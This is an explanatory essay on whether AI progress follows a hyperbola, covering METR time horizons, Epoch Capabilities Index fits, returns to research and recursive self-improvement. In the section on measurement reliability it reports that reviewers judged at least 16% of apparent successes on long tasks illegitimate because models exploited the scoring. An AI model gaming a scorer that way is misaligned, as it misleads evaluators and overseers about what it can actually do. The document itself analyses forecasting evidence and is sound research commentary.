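Hyperbolic growth requires the whole cycle of invention, development and adoption to keep getting shorter. Once the cycle reaches a minimum length, such as ten years, growth becomes exponential, or super-exponential if each new technology improves performance by a larger factor than the last. Either way, there is no singularity, because only a finite number of technologies fit into any finite time.

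The next technology also has to exist and be worth paying for. Nagy and colleagues (2011) cite an estimate that the cost of a chip factory doubles every three years, so even regular progress takes growing investment. In the early 1950s, the US Air Force was among the first to extrapolate technological trends systematically, to decide which planes to fund, according to The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* The official speed record for aeroplanes rose from 41 km/h in 1906 to 3,530 km/h in 1976, or 6.4 doublings, but no jet has officially beaten it since, because faster flight causes severe heating and high fuel costs, and few customers need it. Rockets are much faster, so whether the trend ended in 1976 depends on whether they count as the next S-curve.

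Existing records contain too few S-curves to show whether the intervals shrink by a fixed factor. The computing data cover four broad technologies: mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. That gives three changeovers with two intervals between them, and so only one ratio.

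## Do measures of AI capability follow a hyperbola?

Faster computers are only one reason why AI systems improve, so the computing record can't show how fast their capabilities are growing. Researchers have mostly looked for a hyperbola in two other records. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines each model's results on many tests into a single score. The time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half of the time. Both have risen faster since 2024, but a one-time speed-up explains this about as well as a hyperbola does.

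### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, listed here roughly from the slowest growth to the fastest:

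| Curve | Score y at time t | What it means if y is the logarithm of A |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | A grows exponentially |
| Two lines, for reasoning and other models | a + bt for each group | Exponential, with a jump and a change of rate |
| Line with at most one break | a + bt before and after | Exponential, with at most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slightly super-exponential |
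| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Super-exponential, no singularity |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Super-exponential, no singularity |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Double exponential |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ - t) | Singularity at t₀ |

They compared the curves in expanding-window tests, fitting each curve to data up to a date in 2024 or early 2025 and then refitting it as later data were added. They scored each curve mainly on its errors over the six months after each fit.

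For three of the four measures, the two separate lines gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, started higher than other models and improved two to three times as fast. This held whether the researchers counted only record-breaking models or all the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The break is more credible than one chosen just to improve the fit because it has an independent explanation. The first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024. Around the same time, developers began using more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results during training. But the researchers divided the models into these two groups in hindsight, which nobody could have done in early 2024. Several accelerating curves also forecast each measure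 well, so the study doesn't establish a precise growth law.

A single straight line fitted WeirdML best, showing no acceleration. This may be because developers hadn't focused on training models to work with few attempts and no tools, as WeirdML requires. But the index covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which could also be too short to reveal a change of pace. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

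The study's hyperbola also needs careful interpretation. Epoch AI fitted it to the logarithm of the time horizon, so it isn't a hyperbola in the horizon itself. It corresponds to

dA/dt = kA(log A)²

which Ord gives as an example of growth that is faster than any hyperbola. If the horizon followed an ordinary hyperbola, its logarithm would be a constant minus log(t* - t)/(r - 1), and none of the eight curves has that form. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but it didn't directly test whether the time horizon obeys the growth equation with r above 1.

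By a rough check, the ECI has continued in a nearly straight line since its change of pace. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a score of 150 on Epoch AI's scale, and in September 2026 Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, close to the 14 a year that Epoch AI estimates for the whole period since September 2024. If the index followed a hyperbola, the line for reasoning models would also have to bend upwards.

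### Twelve hours, or more

METR measures time horizons with about 230 tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. For each AI model, it fits a curve to the success rate on tasks of length t:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The time horizon is h, because the formula gives a success rate of 50% when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

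| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the current set of tasks. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent horizons by up to 20%, and the value for Opus 4.6 includes the correction. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in the same month, has a horizon of at least 16 hours according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

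From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled 7.7 times. Each doubling took an average of 5.7 months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 3.2 months after it. *METR Time Horizons* describes the same change as an increase in growth from about threefold per year before 2024 to tenfold per year.

A hyperbola can match these averages. If each doubling takes 86% as long as the last (an r of about 1.2), the curve passes through the values for GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 and becomes infinite around the middle of 2027. But a hyperbola has three unknowns, so one can fit any three measurements that show growth speeding up, as with the brain tumours that had only three scans each. An exponential whose rate changed once, in late 2024 or early 2025, also passes through the same points and never becomes infinite.

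### The hyperbolas of 2025

Soon after GPT-5 came out, a post on the forum LessWrong fitted hyperbolas of the form

h = C / (t* - t)^q

to METR's data, where q equals 1/(r - 1). The critical time was 6 November 2025 for q = 1, 6 May 2026 for q = 2 and 15 November 2026 for q = 3. All three appeared to fit much better than an exponential. With q = 2, for example, the total squared error was 0.21, compared with 1.29 for the exponential.

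A reply found that the comparison was unfair because the post had fitted the hyperbolas to the horizons in hours but the exponential to their logarithms, and had then scored them all in hours. Errors on the longest horizons dominate a score in hours, and the exponential had not been fitted to minimise them. When the reply fitted the exponential to the hours as well, its error fell to 0.107, about half the hyperbola's. Fitting both curves to the logarithms also favoured the exponential. The post's author accepted the correction.

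In the original fits, the error kept falling as q increased, up to q = 40, where r is only 1.025 and the curve is almost exponential. The post preferred small values of q partly because they are typical in physics, so the early singularity dates came partly from that assumption.

Later measurements allow an out-of-sample test. This table shows what the published curves imply for early February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out. METR had changed its tasks by then, which raised GPT-5's horizon from 2.3 to 3.6 hours, so the last column increases the predictions by the same proportion:

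| Curve fitted in 2025 | Critical time | Predicted horizon | Adjusted for the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | none | 5.6 hours | 9 hours |
| Hyperbola, r = 1.33 | November 2026 | 10 hours | 16 hours |
| Hyperbola, r = 1.5 | May 2026 | 21 hours | 32 hours |
| Hyperbola, r = 2 | November 2025 | none, already infinite | none |

The measured horizon was 12 hours, about midway between the adjusted predictions of the exponential and the mildest hyperbola. The simple hyperbola failed outright, but the measurement can't distinguish between the other three curves because its uncertainty range is 5 to 61 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

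The curves soon moved much further apart. By late July 2026, the mildest hyperbola predicted a horizon of a month of full-time work, while even the adjusted exponential predicted only about 21 hours, roughly an eighth as long. But METR's tasks can't measure a horizon as long as a month, so the data ran out just as the predictions became easy to tell apart.

### An S-curve that has already turned

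The same data can support a forecast of slowing growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, where the yearly gain starts to shrink, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

Ge and colleagues' logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison has the same flaw as the hyperbolas of 2025, because the logistic curve was fitted to the horizons themselves and METR's exponential to their logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors aren't directly comparable.

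Newer models have since passed the curve's ceiling. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2.3 hours on the old tasks, and the curve fits closely, so the curve's ceiling can't be much above five hours. Adjusted for the new tasks, that is about eight hours. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 includes eight hours, but its central estimate of 12 hours and the 16 hours or more for Mythos Preview are well above that.

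Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to reject. It treats an AI's horizon as the product of its basic ability and its skill at reasoning, each of which follows an S-curve. Basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would reach its own in June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves, evenly spaced in time, can keep growing rapidly until the last one levels off. Further growth would need a new breakthrough, much as computing needed new kinds of machine.

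This is a plausible account of the past, but the date in June 2026 is based on little more than a year of data on reasoning models, and it is hard to tell from early data where an S-curve will level off. Ge and colleagues mean their work to challenge confidence in exponential growth, not to forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

### Four shapes that fit equally well

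*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's newer results with a method that exam boards use to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the students are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks. The method allows two tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, whereas METR's own formula uses only the length.

The analysis tried four shapes for how ability grows over time. All four predicted the results about equally well, but their average forecasts differ by years:

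| Growth in ability | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levels off | almost never | almost never |

The analysis also included a curve with a finite-time singularity. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible dates for the singularity and narrows it if some dates fit the data better than others. The range hardly changed, so METR's results contained almost no information about when a singularity would occur, or whether one would.

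A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 should favour a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. Adding the older models didn't change the overall result, but it revealed a bend in the data around mid-2024 that none of the smooth curves fit well. The analysis didn't include a line with a break, the kind of curve that did best in Epoch AI's tests.

### How solid are the latest measurements?

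A hyperbola differs most from an exponential at the end of the record, where METR's measurements are least reliable. None of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours. For many of the longest tasks, METR has only estimated how long a person would need, because nobody has completed them under timed conditions. One METR statistician said that about five of the 30 longest have measured human times.

A few tasks can therefore change a model's horizon a lot. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, but its horizon was only 59 minutes. It failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. The post warns against drawing large conclusions from just 14 tasks.

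METR has shown how much Opus 4.6's result depends on similar details:

| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | about 7.6 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7.2 hours |

The second row looks paradoxical because better results on short tasks lower the horizon. Opus 4.6 fails a few very easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only with a gentle slope, which also keeps the predicted success rate high on very long tasks. Without the failures, the slope is steeper and the curve falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

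These changes matter for the choice of curve because they affect older models less. They would lower the last point from 12 hours to 7.2, nearly three quarters of a doubling, but barely move most of the others. That would weaken the evidence for acceleration within the past year. However, the correction for task lengths is very uncertain, and METR found nothing improper about Opus 4.6's strong results on the public tasks.

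Cheating could also account for some of the recent rise in horizons, if newer models cheat more often than older ones. Metavert reports that reviewers in a METR study judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate, for example because a model had exploited the scoring.

### Does the horizon have to accelerate?

Some forecasters expect the horizon to grow super-exponentially for reasons that don't depend on the fit. The best known are at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. They argue that long projects rely on general skills such as planning, checking one's work and recovering from mistakes, and that an AI that can work for a year already has most of these. Going from one second to one day should therefore take more new skills than going from one year to 100,000 years, although both are nearly 17 doublings.

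They also argue that if AI is ever able to do everything people do, its horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some stage. People can carry on with a project for as long as it takes, so such an AI would seem to have an infinite horizon, and an exponential never reaches infinity in a finite time.

In their forecasting model, a parameter d sets how hard each doubling of the horizon is compared with the one before. If AI research advances at a steady pace, d = 0.92 means that each doubling takes 92% as long as the last, so r is 1.12. All the remaining doublings together then take 12.5 times as long as the next one. With d = 1, growth is exponential and the total time is infinite.

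The forecasts depend heavily on d. According to *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, changing d from 0.92 to 1 moves the model's date for superintelligence from July 2034 to some time after 2045. With another set of assumptions, changing it from 0.85 to 1 moves the date from December 2027 to November 2034. METR (2026) accepts that there is a good argument for eventual super-exponential growth, but says there is little data on how strong it will be.

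The AI safety researcher Jacob Hilton thinks a super-exponential fit to current horizons should get no more than about 5% of the weight in a forecast (*Jacob Hilton's Shortform*). He attributes the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which developers could scale up quickly because they started with small amounts. That scaling has to slow down once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of their computing costs. *METR Time Horizons* makes the same argument and predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027.

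Hilton doubts that general skills make long projects easy. Combining ten projects of a million years each into one of ten million years could be a hard problem of its own. He compares the argument to saying that a chess program needs fewer new skills to climb from 3400 to 3500 Elo than from 2400 to 2500, which isn't what happened. He also gives a reason to expect the horizon to grow exponentially if computing power does. A task twice as long provides feedback half as often, so training a model to do it should take about twice as much computing power.

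One of the AI Futures forecasters replied that he mostly agrees about the data and bases his view on the argument about skills. He rejects the chess comparison because a rating of 3400 is far above any human's, whereas the question is how an AI reaches the level of a top human. From that point of view, the step from a million years to ten million is tiny.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about tasks far longer than any METR can test. Hilton thinks growth is fairly likely to become super-exponential eventually, once AI speeds up AI research. For now, he would fit an exponential to the last year of data to forecast one year ahead, and to the last five years of data to forecast five years ahead.

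### A singularity that depends on the scale

The same progress in AI can be linear on one scale and exponential on another, as with chess ratings and odds. But Ord shows that switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't remove a singularity, because if a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm. A singularity does disappear on a scale with a maximum, such as the percentage of tasks that a model gets right.

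A simple model of long tasks, which Ord has also proposed, illustrates this. Suppose an AI has the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, and that developers reduce this chance by 0.2 percentage points a month:

| Month | Chance of a fatal error per minute | Success on one-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 55% | 1.2 hours |
| 1 | 0.8% | 62% | 1.4 hours |
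| 2 | 0.6% | 70% | 1.9 hours |
| 3 | 0.4% | 79% | 2.9 hours |
| 4 | 0.2% | 89% | 5.8 hours |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | infinite |

The horizon follows a simple hyperbola with r = 2, even though the error rate falls in a straight line and there is no feedback. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity because it comes from the way something is measured. If the error rate instead halved every month, it would never reach zero, and the horizon would grow exponentially.

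Hilton has proposed another model, which fits METR's results about as well. It treats a task as an opponent whose strength is proportional to the task's length, so an AI with horizon h has odds of h to t of succeeding at a task of length t. An AI with a horizon of four hours would have odds of 4 to 1 on a one-hour task. The horizon is then a measure of the AI's strength, and its logarithm works like an Elo rating, so the horizon grows exponentially when the rating rises steadily. In this model the horizon can become infinite only if the AI's strength does, so whether a capable enough AI must have an infinite horizon depends on which model is closer to the truth.

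An AI's time horizon also depends on what counts as success. METR requires the same success rate at every task length, but even people may not achieve 50% on extremely long tasks. One alternative is to find the longest task on which an AI is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. This horizon becomes infinite once the AI's success rate falls no faster than theirs as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. It dropped to 36 minutes under the assumption that better-motivated testers would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks.

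The choice of scale can also hide acceleration. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-serious post from February 2026, fitted hyperbolas to five indicators of AI progress. Only the fit to the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour gave a particular critical time, in 2034. The post concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement accelerates. But one of the other indicators is a test score that can't exceed 100%, and another has only two data points. A third, the amount of text a dollar buys, is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means exponential growth.

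Even a real singularity in METR's measure would not show that AI could do every kind of work. Ord points out that an AI with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of task in the test at any length, but might still be poor at learning from experience or at original work. METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require them to work with others.

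## Could AI that improves AI produce hyperbolic growth?

People did nearly all AI research in most of the years the benchmarks cover, so past scores can't show what will happen if AI takes over that work. Forecasters instead start with an equation for how researchers produce ideas, replace the researchers in it with AI, and check whether growth becomes hyperbolic.

### Software that supplies its own researchers

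The equation goes back to Charles Jones's explanation of why more American researchers hadn't brought faster productivity growth. In the form that Ord uses, it reads

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1-β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that measures how productive each one is.

The exponent λ is lower when researchers duplicate more of each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 41% more.

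The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(-β). If β is 1, the rate halves every time A doubles.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, using a fixed amount of computing power C. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L = CA. Substituting this gives

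dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ-β)

This is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ - β. When A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is larger than β, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if λ is smaller.

Ord points out that this describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, because there are more researchers but they are no more intelligent. Chan and colleagues get the same equation for more capable researchers, but only by assuming that each improvement in training efficiency is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers. They call this assumption potentially questionable.

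### One case on each side of the line

Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. This table compares it with a case in which λ is slightly smaller than β. In both cases, the first doubling of A takes 4.5 months.

| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.80, β = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback exponent r | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 76% | 115% |
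| Growth in A after 17 months | about 320-fold | about 9-fold |
| Growth rate after 17 months | about 10 times the initial rate | 0.64 times the initial rate |

The first case would reach its singularity two months later, in month 19.

But a λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. Ord limits λ to at most 1 because researchers duplicate work. If λ is 1 and β falls in the same proportion, to 0.72, r is 1.28 and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. Growth accelerates if the ratio of λ to β is above 1, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them.

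AI could also speed up research enormously without producing hyperbolic growth. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that an AI needs about 500,000 to do a day of a researcher's work. If AI systems of expert ability cost no more to run than current ones, those tokens could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands the leading companies employ.

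Suppose the workforce becomes 1,000 times as large, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1. Progress is 32 times as fast at first. Each doubling of A then lowers the growth rate by 29%, and after ten doublings the rate is back to what it was before the workforce grew. Anyone who measured only the first few months could mistake this jump for the start of hyperbolic growth.

### Estimates of the returns to research

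Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Growth accelerates if the ratio is above 1, which is the same condition as r above 1.

If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, growth in the number of researchers must have exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. The returns to research then equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale those rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the returns are 1.07.

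In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated the returns for five kinds of software. Tadepalli compares his result with theirs and with three reports from 2025, one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, one by Davidson and Tom Houlden, and one by Ho and Parker Whitfill:

| Source | Kind of software | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
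| | Computer vision | | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| | Reinforcement learning | | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| | Logic problem solvers | | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| | Linear programming | | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | AI at fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

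Most central estimates are above 1, but most ranges include values below 1. Chess, which has the best data, has the lowest central estimate. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, summarises the 2024 results as returns of about 1.25 and allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in how fast ideas get harder to find.

Erdil and colleagues also warn that dividing one growth rate by the other probably overestimates the returns for chess substantially. Tadepalli's 1.07 comes from this kind of division, so correcting even a small overestimate would bring it below 1.

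Chan and colleagues list reasons the estimates could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly in the years the estimates cover, and some software advances, such as the transformer design behind current language models, help much more at large scale. With fixed computing power, the returns would probably be lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including these would raise the estimates. Research effort is also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill count published researchers, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields.

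Returns only slightly above 1 would hardly matter in practice. If they are 1.07 and β is 1, each doubling takes 95% as long as the last, and the growth rate rises tenfold only after 47 doublings, which would make software about 100 trillion times as efficient. Software could easily reach a physical limit before then.

### Do experiments need ever more computing power?

More AI researchers may not help if they lack the computing power to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

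Suppose progress depends on the number of experiments, so L counts experiments instead of researchers. If an experiment means training a small model to a fixed level of ability, better software reduces the computing power it needs, so L rises with A and the feedback works as before. But if an experiment is informative only when it uses, say, 1% as much computing power as the largest training run, a fixed stock of chips can run only the same number of experiments as the software improves. L then stays constant, r falls to 1 - β, and growth slows.

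Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from work by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu. The limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Whether they have to is unclear. Developers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and more research could improve these predictions. But small experiments may miss factors that matter only at large scale.

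Better software may also need more chips to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that training methods improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In their extreme example, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the software and T is the computing power used for training. Once A exceeds T, better software adds nothing until T rises too.

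They also reply that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing. If it stopped growing, developers would have a reason to look for other methods.

Data could run short as well. Internet text is growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress past 2028, according to an estimate that Chan and colleagues cite. AI systems can produce their own training data where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. In fields such as biology, new data may have to come from slower and more expensive experiments.

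### Tasks that only people can do

If AI can do only part of the research, the remaining tasks limit the whole. Tadepalli calculates the limit. Let α be the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed

L(1 - α)^(-1/(1-σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, who concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do. If σ is 0, every task is indispensable, and automating 90% of them raises output at most tenfold. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold. The choice of σ therefore matters a great deal, and the estimates he cites vary widely.

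For any fixed α, growth eventually slows because the tasks left to people limit it. But in this model, growth can explode without full automation if the share of those tasks shrinks fast enough. Efficiency also has to improve fast enough, because a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast that share shrinks. In METR's tasks, the amount of work falls with task length fast enough that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to better software. This gives a capability return of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, while his efficiency return of 1.07 is just above it.

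When he varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He warns that this 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. His most direct measure of efficiency is the falling amount of computing power that open models need for a given score on a science test. It would put the efficiency return at 1.36, but it covers few models and a short period, so he averages it with other estimates.

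The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so it probably overstates the likelihood of an explosion. It assumes that AI research consists of tasks like METR's, and that the same regular pattern holds for tasks far longer than those METR has measured. AI with a longer time horizon may still be unable to choose research directions if that is a different kind of task from writing code.

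Cunningham and colleagues describe how growth could speed up and then stall for a similar reason. If training requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, making that one infinitely efficient only doubles overall efficiency. Some processes also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

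### More than one feedback loop

Better software can also help design chips, and revenue from AI can pay for more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that several loops, each too weak to produce explosive growth alone, can produce it together.

For example, suppose that a 1% improvement in either software or hardware raises its own yearly gain by 0.6% and the other's by 0.5%. Alone, each has an r of 0.6, so its growth rate falls. But when both improve by 1%, the yearly gain in each rises by 1.1%, so together they have an r of 1.1.

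In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Tasks that resist automation don't prevent it if automation advances fast enough. The result shows that low returns in software research alone don't rule out an explosion. The six-year estimate is less reliable, because new chips depend on factories that take years to build.

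### Why each round of improvement matters

Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can also take three months or more. Developers can shorten this by repeatedly improving an existing model or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how much time these methods can save. Ord argues that the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop, determines whether a singularity is possible.

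He starts with a more general equation, dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any positive function. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb from the starting value A₀ to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), with A running from A₀ to infinity

There is a singularity only if this integral is finite. It is infinite for A log A, which gives double exponential growth, but finite for A(log A)^1.01. Measurements over a limited range can't show whether there will be a singularity, because growth could later speed up enough to produce one or slow down enough to prevent one. Ord therefore treats a measured r above 1 as only limited evidence for an explosion.

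The equation also assumes that every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. Real AI systems improve in rounds:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, it grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. Every value is still finite, as in Roodman's toy economy. If all rounds take the same time, only a finite number of them fit in before any given date, so no choice of f can produce a singularity. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never shorter than some minimum, such as a day.

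Even modest delays make a large difference. This table shows the r = 1.39 case again, first with continuous feedback and then with a new model every three months. In both, A initially grows by 13.5% of its starting value per month, but in the second, that monthly gain changes only when a new model arrives.

| Month | Continuous feedback | New model every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
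| 12 | 13 | 5.2 |
| 18 | about 1,900 | 18 |
| 24 | none, infinite in month 19 | 109 |
| 30 | none | about 2,000 |

The delayed version still accelerates, and it reaches about 2,000 a year later than the continuous one. It just never becomes infinite.

A singularity is possible again if the rounds themselves keep getting shorter. Let T_n be the length of round n and ΔA_n the improvement it brings. Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

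- T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + ... has a finite sum
- ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + ... grows without limit

Rounds that each take half as long as the last meet the first condition. Rounds that take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't, because their total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity however much each round adds to A. A shrinking doubling time isn't enough for a singularity, because A can double many times within a single round.

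We can learn little from the theorem about how fast AI would improve in the first few rounds. In one of Ord's examples, round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A has more than 600 digits after four rounds and about two units of time, but it never reaches a singularity. In another, round n takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. This leads to a singularity after about 100 units of time, but A gains only about 14 in the first million rounds. The first example is far more alarming for anyone worried about the next few years.

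### The phases that Ord expects

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. A successor to today's chip-making machines would take decades, and a better training method takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from that to run out quickly unless the model itself improves too. He sketches the following sequence:

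1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially.
2. AI does more and more of it, rounds get shorter, and growth is super-exponential.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again, but much faster.
4. AI approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off.

A hyperbola could fit the second phase well. Suppose each round improves A by 50% and takes 90% as long as the last, so r is 1.26. If rounds shrink from six months to about a week, the pattern lasts for 31 rounds, or just under five years, and A doubles 18 times. World output has doubled fewer times than that since 10,000 BC. Afterwards, A would still grow by 50% every week until something else stopped it.

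The sequence assumes that each round brings the same percentage improvement. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, the second phase could end much earlier. The ceiling could also be low, for example because training data run out. Ord stresses that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would compress a decade of progress into a year.

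### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues have made a rough estimate of whether progress in current AI could accelerate with no further growth in computing power or human researchers. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their data, doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the index. They put the returns to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. This means the next doubling of efficiency requires twice the research effort. For progress to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, which works out at about 15% per point.

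The actual effect seems to be smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, they would have become about nine times as productive.

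Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable or productive, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. Research also needs more than people's work, so doubling their productivity doesn't double research effort.

But the threshold is uncertain too. One estimate they cite is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the returns would be about 2.1 and the threshold only 7% per point, below the 9% from Anthropic's survey.

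An average since early 2025 can also hide a recent change. If the first eight points brought no benefit and the next eight brought the whole fourfold gain, the recent effect would be 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their estimate suggests the feedback has been too weak for that so far, but the margin is small compared with the errors.

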